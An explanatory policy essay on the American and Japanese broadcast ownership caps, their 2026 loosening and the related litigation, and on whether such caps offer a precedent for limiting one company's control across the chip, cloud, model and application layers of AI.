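# Broadcast ownership caps as a precedent for limiting one developer's control of the AI stack

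## Networks, stations and the layers of AI

A broadcast ownership cap is a fixed limit on how many television or radio stations one owner may hold. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, set its first television cap in 1941, at three stations per owner. Japan also limits how many broadcasters one party may own or control. Both countries moved to loosen these rules in 2026. The FCC (2026) voted in August to repeal the American cap, which by then stood at 39 per cent of the country's television households and remains in effect until 11 January 2027. In Japan, an expert panel of the communications ministry approved a draft report in May that points towards letting one company run several television channels in the same region, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Allow Broadcasters to Run Multiple Channels in Same Region* (2026).

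These rules are relevant to AI because some of the biggest station owners they restrained also supplied stations with programmes, and regulators worried about a supplier owning too many of its outlets. Similarly, the companies that build the leading AI models also sell products that run on those models, and a few own the data centres they use.

### How television divides the work

A network is a company that supplies a schedule of programmes to many local stations. The four large networks in the United States are ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC. Each reaches viewers over the air through stations its parent company owns in some cities and through affiliates elsewhere. An affiliate is a local station that carries the network's programmes under contract but belongs to someone else. Viewers can hardly tell the two kinds of station apart, since both show the same network drama in the evening and local news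 at other hours.

Networks tend to buy stations in the largest cities, so a few stations can reach a large audience. ABC's eight stations reach 20.7 per cent of the national audience, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026), the July draft of the repeal order. "Reach" here means the share of television households in markets where the owner has a station, whether or not they watch it. Each of the other three networks reaches between 19 and 25 per cent through the stations it owns.

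Broadcast stations need a licence, but networks do not. Airwaves are scarce, and letting one company use a channel shuts out everyone else who might have wanted it, so the government requires the licence holder to operate in the public interest. *Empowering Local Broadcast TV Stations to Meet Their Public Interest Obligations* (FCC, 2025) explains that an affiliate, as the licence holder, is responsible for everything it broadcasts, including the network's programmes. The agency regulates networks indirectly, through the stations they own and the contracts they sign with affiliates. The ABC network has no licence to renew, so when the FCC ordered early licence renewals from ABC in April 2026, the company filed for the eight stations it owns, as the law firm Wiley reported in *FCC Puts Broadcasters on Notice of Public Interest Expectations* (2026).

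An affiliate also has a legal right, known as preemption, to refuse or replace network programmes. FCC rules forbid any contract clause that stops a station from refusing a programme it reasonably finds unsuitable, or from replacing one with something of greater local or national importance. Affiliates have told the FCC that networks restrict this right through narrow contract terms and high financial penalties, and that a station can lose its affiliation if it uses the right too freely.

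That right is one reason for a network to own stations. In 2001 the average affiliate preempted 9.5 hours of prime-time programming and the average network-owned station 6.8. Both figures are small, since a network fills about a thousand hours of prime time a year, but the FCC relied on the gap in 2003 as evidence that affiliates use their independence. The other reason is money. Cable and satellite companies pay stations for the right to carry them, and networks now collect fees from their affiliates equal to about half of that income on average. When a network owns the station, it keeps all of that income. The incentive to own stations has weakened lately, since networks can send programmes straight to viewers through streaming services such as Peacock and Paramount+. ABC, CBS and Fox own fewer stations than they did in 2003, though NBC owns three more.

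In Japan, stations run the television networks. Five Tokyo broadcasters, known as key stations, each make most of a full schedule, broadcast it themselves and supply it under network agreements to local stations elsewhere, most of which serve a single prefecture. The country has 127 commercial terrestrial television companies, each with its own broadcast area, according to the communications ministry's *放送政策の動向* (2026), a chapter of its annual white paper. Local affiliates make only about a tenth of what they show. *デジタル時代における放送の将来像と制度の在り方に関する取りまとめ（第４次）* (2026), the final report of the ministry's expert panel on the future of broadcasting, also describes how affiliates are funded. Key stations pay them for the airtime that network programmes fill, whereas in America affiliates pay the networks. Japanese affiliates rely heavily on these payments, and when a scandal pushed one key station into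 loss in 2025, its affiliates' earnings suffered too.

### The four layers of AI

An AI product depends on layers of other products, which the industry calls the stack. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the stack into four layers. The bottom layer is chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. The second is cloud computing, the servers, storage and network links that companies rent out to others. These two layers supply what the industry calls compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model. The third layer is models. The most important here are foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The top layer is applications, the only layer most people use directly.

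ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, depends on all four layers. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, traced it as it stood in January 2026. A user types a question into the chatbot, which is the application, and the chatbot passes it to one of OpenAI's GPT models, such as GPT-5.2. OpenAI trained those models largely in Microsoft's data centres, on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures. Narechania and Sitaraman traced the same product in 2024 and found the same companies, though the model was then GPT-4. One product is weak evidence, but it fits their broader claim that the industry's basic structure changes much more slowly than the models do.

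OpenAI sells its models through its own chatbot and through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside developers' software send requests to the models. These developers are customers and often competitors as well. Windsurf, a start-up with a leading AI coding tool, used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, by default. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the start-up's access, and Anthropic's executives said openly that they did not want to help a competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic had another motive, because it sells its own coding tool.

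Amazon, Google and Microsoft each work in all four layers, designing chips, renting out cloud computing, offering foundation models and controlling important applications. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly make models and applications. They depend on the bigger firms for compute, and some of those suppliers are also their investors. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and both have also invested in Anthropic, as have Amazon and Google.

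If AI is compared with television, the model developer corresponds to the network, its own chatbot to an owned station, and a company like Windsurf to an affiliate. The comparison is loose. An affiliate has a licence and a legal right to refuse the network's programmes, whereas Windsurf had only its terms with Anthropic. Scarcity also occurs at a different layer. Television outlets were scarce because the airwaves have room for only so many stations, so a programme supplier that bought them up could leave its rivals with nowhere to air their programmes. AI outlets are plentiful and new applications appear constantly, but chips, cloud capacity and models good enough to build on are scarce. An ownership cap for AI would therefore have to apply to those lower layers rather than to outlets.

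### Horizontal limits, vertical limits and a number that did both jobs

A horizontal limit restricts how much of a single stage of supply one company may own. A vertical limit restricts ownership across successive stages, such as programmes and the stations that show them. The FCC once imposed both on American cable television. Its horizontal limit capped any cable operator at 30 per cent of subscribers nationwide. Its vertical limit restricted how many channels on a cable system could go to programmers in which the operator had a stake. The federal appeals court in Washington threw out the channel rule in 2001 and the subscriber cap in 2009.

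The station cap is horizontal in form. It limits the number of stations one company may own, or the share of households they may reach, and the limit is the same for every owner. When the owner is a network, the cap also limits how far a programme supplier can own its outlets, although it contains no rule about programmes. A network that may reach at most 39 per cent of households through its own stations has to reach the other 61 per cent through stations owned by others, and has to negotiate with those owners. (These figures leave aside a discount for certain stations, which could raise the real ceiling as high as 78 per cent.)

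By 2003 the FCC's main stated reason for keeping a national cap was to protect the affiliates' bargaining position. It had already decided that a cap did little for competition or the range of viewpoints, reasoning that a viewer in one city loses nothing when the local station's owner buys another station elsewhere. The FCC chose a cap of 45 per cent, which Congress cut to 39 the next year. Under any cap below half, a network's own stations could not reach more of the country than its affiliates did together.

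Much of the argument over the cap is easier to follow if its two jobs are kept separate. The FCC's point about the viewer in one city is a good reply to fears about large station groups but is irrelevant to fears about networks that own their outlets. In 2018 the affiliates tried to separate the jobs formally by asking for a 39 per cent cap with no discount on network-owned stations and a much looser rule for everyone else. Several opponents, including the networks, replied that it would be arbitrary to treat similar stations differently because of who owned them. By 2025 the affiliates had stopped asking, which the FCC takes as a sign that the cap was no longer useful against the networks. But owners of affiliated stations may instead have wanted room to grow and preferred a clean repeal to a fight over the terms.

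Of the two countries, only the United States capped the share of the national audience that one owner could reach. The ministry's white paper describes the Japanese principle as a limit on the number of broadcasts that one party may hold or control. In practice, Japan counts stations and the areas they serve, and uses voting rights to determine who controls a station. The difference shows in what each country chose to loosen. The Japanese panel considered the case of one company with several channels in the same region. The American national cap never restricted that case, because a market's households count towards an owner's reach once it has one station there, and a second station adds nothing. A separate American rule limits how many stations one company may own in a single market.

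### Carrying the idea over

Limits on networks' ownership of stations were meant to keep enough stations independent that a network had to bargain with them. Could a cap at each layer of AI, or on the number of layers one company may occupy, likewise make a dominant developer bargain with independent companies?

A limit on the number of layers and a cap on share within each layer would affect different companies. If the law allowed a company to work in at most two layers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would each have to leave two of their four, however small their business there, while OpenAI could keep its models and chatbot and grow in both without limit. If the law instead capped each company's share of each layer, Google could stay in all four by keeping its share of each below the cap. The cap would put pressure on the leader of each layer, even if that company owned nothing in the others.

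A share cap would keep some of the station cap's double effect. If no company could own more than 30 per cent of cloud capacity, a developer with its own cloud would have no control over at least 70 per cent, and rivals could get compute there. How much this helped them would depend on who owned that 70 per cent. If three cloud companies that also develop models each held 30 per cent, only 10 per cent would be left to suppliers with no model of their own to favour.

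Proposals for dealing with this overlap fall into three groups. The first would set limits in advance on what one company may own across or within layers. Narechania and Sitaraman support both ownership limits and access rules, and argue for acting early because antitrust suits take years and fix one abuse at a time. The second group, which includes Ramzanali and Rajan, would regulate conduct through access rules that forbid a model provider from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar customers, including its own products. The third favours case-by-case review. The FCC chose this approach for television, reasoning that a fixed limit can block mergers that would serve the public, and that being below the limit does not show that a merger serves the public.

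## How the American cap worked and how it ended

For its first 44 years, the American cap limited only the number of stations one owner could have. In 1985 the FCC also began limiting the share of households those stations could reach, and in 1996 Congress dropped the station limit and kept the household limit. The Communications Act of 1934, which gives the FCC its powers, sets no ownership limit, so the FCC wrote the early caps under its general duty to serve the public interest. Congress first set a figure in 1996, and the courts now have to decide whether the FCC could still change it after that.

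| Year | Limit on one owner | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations, at least 2 of them UHF | FCC |
| 1984 | 12 stations, then no limit after six years | FCC |
| 1985 | 12 stations and 25% of households | FCC, after Congress blocked the 1984 plan |
| 1996 | 35% of households | Congress |
| 2003 | 45% of households (never took effect) | FCC |
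| 2004 | 39% of households | Congress |
| 2026 | No limit, from January 2027 | FCC |

### From three stations to twelve

The FCC set the first limit when television had hardly begun. It capped each owner at three stations, with only one in any given area, to prevent "concentration of control". It raised the cap to five in 1944 but gives no reason for the change in its 2026 history of the rule.

The 1954 rise to seven stations was meant mainly to encourage companies to build UHF stations and had little to do with concentration. Analogue UHF signals, on the channels above 13, reached fewer viewers than VHF signals, on channels 2 to 13. The FCC let an owner have seven stations as long as at least two were UHF, and it acknowledged that spreading ownership was not its only aim.

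By 1984 the FCC had concluded that it could abolish the cap without harming competition or the range of viewpoints. The country had 1,169 television stations, cable lines ran past 64 per cent of television households, and the FCC had evidence that group-owned stations had larger news staffs and produced more news than other stations. To avoid a sudden rush of sales, it let each owner hold up to twelve stations for six years, with no limit after that.

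Congress used a spending act that same year to block the phase-out, according to *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (Gomez, 2026). Gomez, who voted against the 2026 repeal, counts this as the first of three times Congress took the decision away from the FCC. The FCC instead attributes its retreat to its own worry about disrupting the industry. In 1985 it kept the limit of twelve with no end date and added a second limit, 25 per cent of the country's television households. Without the household limit, a group could have used all twelve licences in the twelve largest cities.

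### How the FCC measured reach

To apply the new limit, the FCC counted households by the television markets that Nielsen, the ratings company, draws around each city. A VHF station counted for every household in its market, but a UHF station counted for only half of them because its signal was weaker.

If a company owns a VHF station in a market with 5 per cent of the country's households and a UHF station in a market with 4 per cent, its legal reach is 7 per cent rather than 9, because a UHF station counts for only half of its market's households. If it buys another station in the larger market, its reach stays at 7 per cent, because each market counts only once. Under a 39 per cent cap, a company with only VHF stations could enter markets holding up to 39 per cent of households, while a company with only UHF stations could enter markets holding up to 78 per cent.

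Nexstar, the largest American station group, came close to that upper figure. In August 2025 it agreed to buy Tegna, a rival group with 64 full-power stations. The companies calculated that they would together reach 54.5 per cent of households after the discount, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). Press reports usually gave the undiscounted figure as about 80 per cent. If both numbers are right, the merged company would have only UHF stations in markets with about 51 per cent of households, which count at half, and a VHF station in markets with the other 29 per cent.

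For most of the cap's last 17 years, the FCC counted UHF stations at half value even though the reason for this discount had gone. Full-power stations finished switching from analogue to digital in June 2009, and in digital broadcasting UHF channels work at least as well as VHF channels. The FCC abolished the discount in August 2016, which cut the real ceiling for a UHF owner from 78 per cent to 39 without changing the cap. Two broadcasters with UHF stations asked it to reconsider, and in April 2017, under a new chairman, it restored the discount. It reasoned that the method of counting households and the limit on an owner's reach had to be decided together. Opponents sued, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed their case in 2018 for lack of standing.

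### Why the FCC kept a cap in 2003

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the FCC to raise the limit on the share of households one owner's television stations could reach from 25 to 35 per cent, and to drop its limit on the number of stations one owner could hold. It also told the FCC to review its ownership rules every two years and repeal any that competition had made unnecessary. When the FCC's first review left the 35 per cent cap in place, broadcasters went to court. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had not shown that the cap helped local service, diversity or competition, and sent the decision back to the agency.

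The FCC responded in its 2003 review by dropping diversity and competition as reasons for the cap and relying on the affiliates' bargaining position. A network earns more when every station carries its programmes, since advertisers pay for a national audience. An affiliate earns its money from viewers in one city, who sometimes prefer something else. Affiliates could together press a network to change a programme before it aired, and each could still preempt it. A network that reached most of the country through its own stations could ignore them.

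The FCC's main evidence was that affiliates preempted 9.5 hours of prime-time network programming in 2001, against 6.8 hours for the networks' own stations. It also listed programmes that affiliates had complained about or taken off the air. The difference of about 40 per cent supports the claim that ownership affects what a station does. But the figures cover a single year, so they cannot show whether a cap of 35, 39 or 45 per cent would have made any difference to the affiliates. They also do not show that viewers gained, since a station may replace a network drama with a local debate or with something that earns more money. Affiliates told the FCC that they were preempting less and that networks had become more hostile to the practice, even with a 35 per cent cap in force.

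The FCC also found that the cap did nothing to improve the amount or quality of local news, so the case for it depended only on bargaining power. The FCC thought the cap was too tight. Networks were competing with cable and satellite companies for programmes, and it believed that owning more stations would help them keep good programmes on free television. It therefore raised the cap to 45 per cent, low enough that a network's own stations could not reach more people than its affiliates did together.

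The UHF discount, which the FCC kept, weakened that last safeguard. A network with only UHF stations could have reached 90 per cent of households under a 45 per cent cap, leaving very little for its affiliates.

The 45 per cent cap never took effect. An appeals court suspended it, and in January 2004 Congress set the cap at 39 per cent in another spending act. Tom DeLay, then the House majority leader, negotiated the figure with Senator Ted Stevens. Viacom, which then owned CBS, and News Corporation, which owned Fox, had both grown past 35 per cent, and the new cap let them keep their stations.

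### Whom the cap bound by 2026

In 2003 the cap directly constrained at least two networks, but by 2026 it constrained none. Fox had the largest reach of the four, at 24.2 per cent after the UHF discount, and could still have bought stations covering another 14 per cent of the country. Even if every station Fox owned were UHF, its real reach would be 48.4 per cent, and the other three networks would reach less. Each network therefore still reached less than half the country through its own stations, which is the test the FCC had set in 2003.

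The networks were under the cap partly because they owned fewer stations. Between 2003 and 2024, CBS went from 39 stations to 28 and Fox from 37 to 30. Counting only stations that carry their owner's main network, all four networks had fewer in 2025 than in 2003. Many stations also moved to UHF channels when they went digital, which halved how much they counted toward the cap.

The companies that reached the cap were station groups such as Nexstar, which own affiliates of several networks but no large network. In February 2026 the five largest station groups had a combined market value of about $11 billion, compared with about $344 billion for the parent companies of the four networks. The cap had come to restrain the owners of the stations it was supposed to protect. In 2025 the affiliates' associations for all four networks joined the station divisions of ABC, CBS and Fox in a filing against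 the cap.

A limit on cloud capacity would first bind companies that also develop AI models, because they own the largest cloud businesses. The television cap also bound integrated companies when Congress set it. Networks later shrank their station holdings and independent groups grew by merging, but the cap stayed at the same number for 22 years. An AI cap with a fixed number could likewise end up blocking a merger of independent cloud companies that want the scale to compete with Google or Microsoft.

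### The Nexstar waiver

Nexstar needed an exemption because 54.5 per cent is well above the 39 per cent cap. The FCC's Media Bureau, the staff office that handles broadcasting, granted one on 19 March 2026 without a vote of the commissioners. Nexstar would own 265 full-power stations and promised to sell six, leaving 259, or just under 15 per cent of the country's total. It also promised more local news in the markets it was entering, and offered cable and satellite companies a temporary extension of their existing contracts at the same prices. The bureau also waived the separate local limit, because Nexstar would have more than two stations in 23 markets before the promised sales.

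In 2003 the FCC kept a cap so that networks could not outgrow their affiliates. The bureau now argued that networks had grown so strong, especially through streaming, that applying the cap to Nexstar would defeat its purpose, because a bigger owner of affiliates could stand up to them. This is plausible for bargaining over money but weaker for programmes. The 2003 argument relied on a station in one city choosing what suited that city, and Gomez objects that the biggest groups increasingly decide what their stations air with little local input. A group that replaces a network programme on all its stations at once is acting independently of the network, but the individual stations are not making their own choices.

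Cable and satellite companies opposed the deal because they expected Nexstar to charge them more for carrying its stations. DirecTV and a coalition of 13 states sued under antitrust law, and on 17 April a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the merger. Such an injunction lasts until the trial, which the judge has set for early July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*). On 6 August the judge ruled that Nexstar had violated the order through its board appointments (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments about the injunction on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*).

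Opponents also challenged the waiver itself in the D.C. Circuit. On 9 July the court refused to suspend it, partly because the California injunction already protected the opponents from harm, and dismissed their appeals because the commissioners had not yet reviewed their staff's decision. The court therefore did not decide the most important question for the cap, whether the FCC had any power to let an owner exceed 39 per cent. Nexstar was stopped by antitrust law, which sets no audience limit.

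### The repeal

The commissioners repealed the cap on 6 August 2026, the same day as the California judge's ruling on the board. Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioner Trusty voted in favour and Gomez against. The FCC (2026) released the order on 1 October and published it in the Federal Register on 12 November, effective 11 January 2027. The majority preferred to judge each deal on its merits, and argued that repeal was a modest step because the discount already allowed a reach of 78 per cent. From January, a company that wants to go past 39 per cent will still need the FCC's ordinary approval for the licences it is buying, but no longer a waiver. The limits on stations within a single market remain.

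### Whether only Congress may change the number

In 1996 Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" by raising the limit on one owner's national reach to 35 per cent of households, and in 2004 it changed only the number in that sentence, to 39. Congress never directly prohibited anyone from owning stations that reach more households than that. In the July draft of its repeal order, the FCC interprets the provision as an instruction about one of its own rules. An agency can normally rewrite its own rules, and the FCC had changed this one four times before Congress specified a number.

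The FCC's best support comes from the 2002 case, which it lost. It had argued that it should respect Congress's choice of 35 per cent. The D.C. Circuit replied that the figure was "only the starting point" for further review, and added on rehearing that Congress could have stopped the FCC from changing the cap by putting it in the statute itself. Two years later Congress used the same wording, and courts presume that legislators know how judges have read a phrase when they re-enact it. The same Congress passed neither of two bills that would have written a fixed cap into the Communications Act. Congress had also shown in 2000 that it could be explicit, when it ordered changes to the FCC's rules for low-power radio and barred the FCC from undoing them without a new act.

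Gomez answers that the 2002 judges called 35 per cent a starting point because the law then required the FCC to review the cap every two years. In 2004 Congress exempted the 39 per cent limit from that review. It also gave any owner that goes over the limit by acquiring a station two years to get back under it, and barred the FCC from using forbearance, its power to stop enforcing parts of the communications statutes, for anyone over the limit. Forbearance applies only to duties that Congress has put in a statute, so in Gomez's view Congress must have considered the cap a statutory duty.

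The FCC replies that removing the cap from the periodic review only removed a timetable. It cites a 2004 ruling in which a different appeals court said it had not meant to stop the FCC from reconsidering the UHF discount outside the review. The FCC reads the two-year period as a grace period under whatever cap exists at the time. It finds the forbearance clause puzzling because the forbearance power does not cover broadcasting.

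Neither side can explain the purpose of every clause. If the cap was an ordinary rule, Congress had no reason to forbid forbearance. If the statute fixed the cap, the FCC argues, Congress had no reason to exempt it from a review of the FCC's rules. Gomez reads the review as what had allowed the FCC to change the number, so the exemption took that permission away. The FCC responds that it was changing the cap for decades before the review existed. The dispute is therefore about whether an agency keeps an old power until Congress expressly removes it, or loses it once Congress has chosen a number and closed the obvious route for changing it.

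The two-year clause looks like the FCC's biggest difficulty. The clause remains in force after the rule is repealed, so it will still require owners who pass "the 39 percent national audience reach limitation" to come back into compliance, even though the FCC's rules no longer contain such a limitation. The FCC's reading also means that it could have begun undoing Congress's decision soon after the 2004 act. The FCC answers that it would have needed public comment and a good reason, and that more than two decades have passed since. That explains why nothing happened at once, but not why Congress would have overruled the FCC's 45 per cent cap and then left the FCC free to try again.

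Gomez also relies on the recollections of people who were there. Mike O'Rielly, a former Republican commissioner who took part in the 2004 negotiations, has said that the FCC cannot change the cap, and DeLay calls it "a statute, not a suggestion". Courts give such recollections little weight, and the FCC notes that the D.C. Circuit dismissed a similar statement in 2002. The FCC can point to its own consistency. Under Democratic chairs it concluded that it could change the cap, tentatively in 2013 and firmly in 2016, and the Republican majority of 2026 agrees. American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of statutes in 2024, but the Supreme Court has said that a reading an agency adopted early and kept to can be especially useful evidence of what the statute means.

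### The challenges in court

Opponents first asked the FCC itself to delay lifting the cap. Ten state and regional cable associations filed the Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026) on 2 October, relying mainly on the 2004 act. The broadcasters' lobby urged the FCC to deny the request, according to Law360's *Delay In 39% Audience Cap Lift Not Needed, Broadcasters Say*. A coalition of unions and nonprofits, including the Writers Guild of America's two branches, the NewsGuild and the advocacy group Free Press, sent the FCC a similar request that month.

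Just before Thanksgiving the coalition took its case to the Ninth Circuit and asked the judges to keep the cap in place while they consider the repeal, arguing that the damage would otherwise be irreparable (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Two trade groups, the American Television Alliance, which represents pay-TV companies, and NCTA, which represents the cable industry, filed their own challenges in the D.C. Circuit (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*). None of these challengers is an affiliate. The cable companies are worried about what they pay to carry stations, and the unions about jobs and newsrooms. No party obviously defends the affiliates' bargaining position, which justified the cap in 2003.

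Federal law normally gathers challenges to one agency order in a single court. The choice of court could matter because a D.C. Circuit panel would have to follow that court's 2002 opinions, which both sides quote, while the Ninth Circuit could disagree with them. The coalition's request to keep the cap was still pending on 1 December. Unless a court intervenes, the cap ends on 11 January 2027. If the challengers win after that, the 2004 clause would presumably give any owner whose purchases had taken it past 39 per cent two years to sell enough stations to comply.

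## How Japan limits control of broadcasters

Japan limits how many broadcasters one party may control in each area, whereas the American cap limited how much of the country one owner could reach. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) enforces the Japanese limit through what it calls the principle of excluding concentration of mass media. The aim, set out in Article 91 of the Broadcasting Act, is to give as many people as possible the chance to broadcast, so that as many as possible enjoy freedom of expression through broadcasting. The ministry divides this aim into pluralism, diversity and locality. One respondent to its 2026 consultation complained that these terms remain vague.

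Article 91 concerns the number of separate speakers, whereas the American cap after 2003 concerned affiliates' bargaining position. Under the Japanese principle, one company may not run more than one broadcasting service, directly or through companies it controls, unless an exception applies.

### What counts as control

For terrestrial stations, the ministry judges control by voting shares and shared officers. A party controls a broadcaster if it holds more than a tenth of the votes and already has a station in the same area. If its other station serves a different area, the threshold is a third. A party also controls a broadcaster if the two share more than a fifth of their designated officers, who are senior officers defined in the rules. Sharing one officer is enough if that person works full-time for both or can legally represent both.

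Suppose a company runs Station A and buys shares in Station B in the same prefecture. Holding 8 per cent of the votes does not count as controlling Station B, but holding 12 per cent does. If Station B is in another prefecture, the company can hold 30 per cent without controlling it, but not 35. Even with no shares, the company controls Station B if three of Station B's ten designated officers are also designated officers at Station A, because three in ten is more than a fifth. Two in ten would be allowed, unless one of the two was a full-time or representative officer at both stations.

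The one-tenth threshold is low enough to cover investors who can influence a station without being able to direct it. That matters for AI, where suppliers often hold minority stakes in developers. But the tests leave out contracts, so a local station's dependence on a Tokyo key station's programmes and payments does not count as control, no matter how great it is.

### Holding companies and other exceptions

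The ministry allows exceptions. One party may control up to four radio stations in the same area. The limits are also looser for stations in financial difficulty, and the limits on shared officers are looser for stations with the ministry's approval to show the same programmes across several areas.

The most important exception is the certified broadcasting holding company, a parent company that the ministry allows to own several broadcasters as subsidiaries. Fuji Media Holdings, which owns the Tokyo key station Fuji Television, is one. Until 2026 such a company could own one television station in each area. The rules also limit the share of votes that any one party may hold in the holding company, which makes it harder for a buyer to acquire a chain of stations by taking over the parent.

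The holding company's stations could at first cover no more than twelve prefectures. In August 2022 the ministry's expert panel recommended removing that limit and letting one company control stations in different areas more freely. The ministry loosened its ordinance for terrestrial stations in 2023, according to its white paper. Four stations in Nippon TV's network, in Sapporo, Nagoya, Osaka and Fukuoka, have since come under one holding company, FYCS.

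The twelve-prefecture limit was Japan's closest equivalent to the American national cap, and Japan dropped it three years before the FCC voted to repeal that cap. The parent of a Tokyo key station may now own an affiliate in every other area. The FCC wanted to limit this kind of integration in 2003. Such integration probably matters less in Japan, because affiliates depend so heavily on the key stations for programmes and money that ownership would add little to the key stations' influence.

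### Two television stations in one prefecture

In 2022 the panel wanted to keep the limit of one television station per area, to protect pluralism, diversity and locality. It changed its mind in its May 2026 report, mainly because of the stations' finances. Local stations' operating profit in fiscal 2024 was about 57 per cent lower than ten years earlier, even though advertising had picked up that year. Average sales had fallen since 2004 in areas with three or more commercial stations. The panel also used projections that the population of most regions will shrink by at least a fifth between 2020 and 2050, and by at least 30 per cent in Tohoku and Shikoku.

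The panel argued that two stations under one owner could share offices and staff and spend the savings on programmes or new business. Some members argued that diversity matters more than the other two goals, and that one strong company might cover a region better than several weak ones. The panel did not say how many stations an owner should have. The ministry chose two and called this a restrained change.

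The ministry's limit depends on the kind of station. Most local stations are licensed for one prefecture, and one company may now control two of them in the same prefecture. The big broadcasters based in Tokyo, Osaka and Nagoya are licensed for a whole region, and one company may not control two of them in the same region. These regional broadcasters are financially stronger, and some panel members feared that combining them would increase their market power. One company may control a regional station and a prefectural station whose areas overlap, so a big Tokyo broadcaster could in principle take over Tochigi TV, an independent station in a prefecture north of the capital. The same limits apply to holding companies.

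The change is now in force. The ministry consulted on it from 30 May to 29 June, and its advisory body, the Radio Regulatory Council, approved the draft on 31 August. The ministry lifted the ban on 28 September, as 森 (2026) reported in *｢1局2波｣解禁でローカル局再編は動くか* in the business magazine Toyo Keizai. The ministry had planned for the amendment to take effect on the day it was promulgated. It also gave up its long-standing goal of making four commercial channels available in every region.

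Most of the 35 companies and industry bodies that responded to the consultation accepted the change as one more option, and many insisted that the ministry should not push anyone into a merger. Several doubted that the change would save much money. Kumamoto Kenmin Television pointed out that an owner who keeps both channels still has to fill both schedules, and that local stations have few back-office staff to cut. Aomori Broadcasting thought that merging two companies' cultures could take decades. These are opinions, but the stations know their own costs, and the panel gave no estimate of savings.

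One member of the public calculated the effect on competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If four stations each have 25 per cent of a market, the index is 2,500. If one owner controls two of them, it rises to 3,750 (50² + 25² + 25²). With three equal stations, the same change raises the index from about 3,333 to about 5,556 and gives one owner two-thirds of the market. Real shares are unequal, and the calculation leaves out newspapers, the public broadcaster NHK and the internet. Still, it shows that a limit of two stations per owner protects viewers much less in small markets than in large ones. In a prefecture with only two commercial stations, one company may now control both. Kochi Broadcasting, which operates in a prefecture with three stations, warned that if two of them shared an owner,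 the third would be at a disadvantage in selling advertising.

Another respondent thought the ministry should require a full merger instead of allowing joint control. Someone who checks a story on a second channel may believe they are getting a second opinion when the same company runs both. The ministry replied that it lists on its website anyone who holds more than a tenth of a station's votes, but few viewers are likely to look there.

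The panel had also discussed whether to measure how local a station is, for example by the share of programmes it makes itself. Some members objected that making more programmes costs money, so a strict measure could weaken the stations it was meant to help. The ministry only added a statement to its broadcasting plan that stations should try to have their own programmes and distribute them online, so Japan loosened its ownership limit without any firm requirement about what the new owners must broadcast. Nippon TV objected even to the statement, arguing that such decisions belong to each company. The ministry's paper to the Council records no change to the draft in response to these objections.

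It is too early to say how many owners will use the new rule. 森 suggested Nagasaki as a possible place for a deal, and named shareholdings and network ties as the barriers to reorganisation. A prefecture's stations usually belong to rival networks, so combining two of them also affects two Tokyo key stations.

### Shrinking broadcasters in both countries

Japan's rule counts a station in a small prefecture the same as one in a large prefecture, whereas the American national cap gave more weight to big cities. Japan's rule therefore protects better against one owner dominating a town, while the American cap protected better against one owner reaching most of the country. The FCC may soon loosen its single-market limit too, a change comparable to Japan's in September. *FCC Ready To Melt Radio and TV's Ownership Restrictions* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that an order to "modernize" the FCC's remaining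 limits on radio and television ownership was due at its December meeting.

Japan and the United States both loosened their rules because broadcasters were losing money and viewers to the internet. In Japan, internet advertising overtook terrestrial television advertising in 2019 and was more than twice as large by 2025. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said he feared local television would decline as local newspapers had, according to Hearn's *FCC Lifts 39% Cap But Do TV Stations Squeezed by Big Tech*.

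The FCC and Japan gave relief to different companies, though. The FCC removed its national cap for every owner, including the networks, while Japan kept a numerical limit and excluded combinations of its strongest broadcasters from the relief. Industry decline is a poor reason to exempt the largest AI companies from ownership limits, since their businesses are growing fast. The argument may have some force for a small cloud company or model developer that needs a merger to survive, and Japan's approach suggests that a cap could be looser for such companies than for the leaders.

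### Separating transmission from programmes

Japan also has a rule about the layers of broadcasting, which is closer to the AI question than its limits on the number of stations. One layer is scheduling programmes and the other is transmitting them. Terrestrial broadcasters in Japan traditionally did both. Satellites made that difficult because few programme companies could afford a satellite.

Regular satellite broadcasting began in 1989, and a revision of the Broadcasting Act that year let one company transmit programmes supplied by others. The transmitting company held the licence for the satellite station. The programme companies needed separate approval from the ministry and were responsible for what they showed. A company could therefore start a channel without owning a satellite.

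The 2010 revision of the Act made this a general system. It separated the ministry's approval to broadcast programmes from the licence to run a station, and let terrestrial broadcasters choose whether to split the two. A company that supplies transmission to others may not refuse an approved programme company without good reason, and must file its charges with the ministry. A similar rule for AI would require a cloud company to serve any approved model developer on published terms. The Japanese rule governs access and is not a structural separation, because the Act does not stop one group from owning businesses on both sides.

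Companies without a satellite did enter satellite broadcasting. There are enough specialist channels for their trade association to survey its members every year, most recently in 多チャンネル放送研究所's *2025年多チャンネル放送実態調査* (2026). JCOM, the country's largest cable television company, also has a satellite channel, and the minutes of its programme council, JCOM BS's *第８回 J:COM BS 放送番組審議会 議事概要* (2026), show it scheduling and reviewing its own programmes. These examples do not show how many viewers the newcomers won, or whether they would have entered under other rules.

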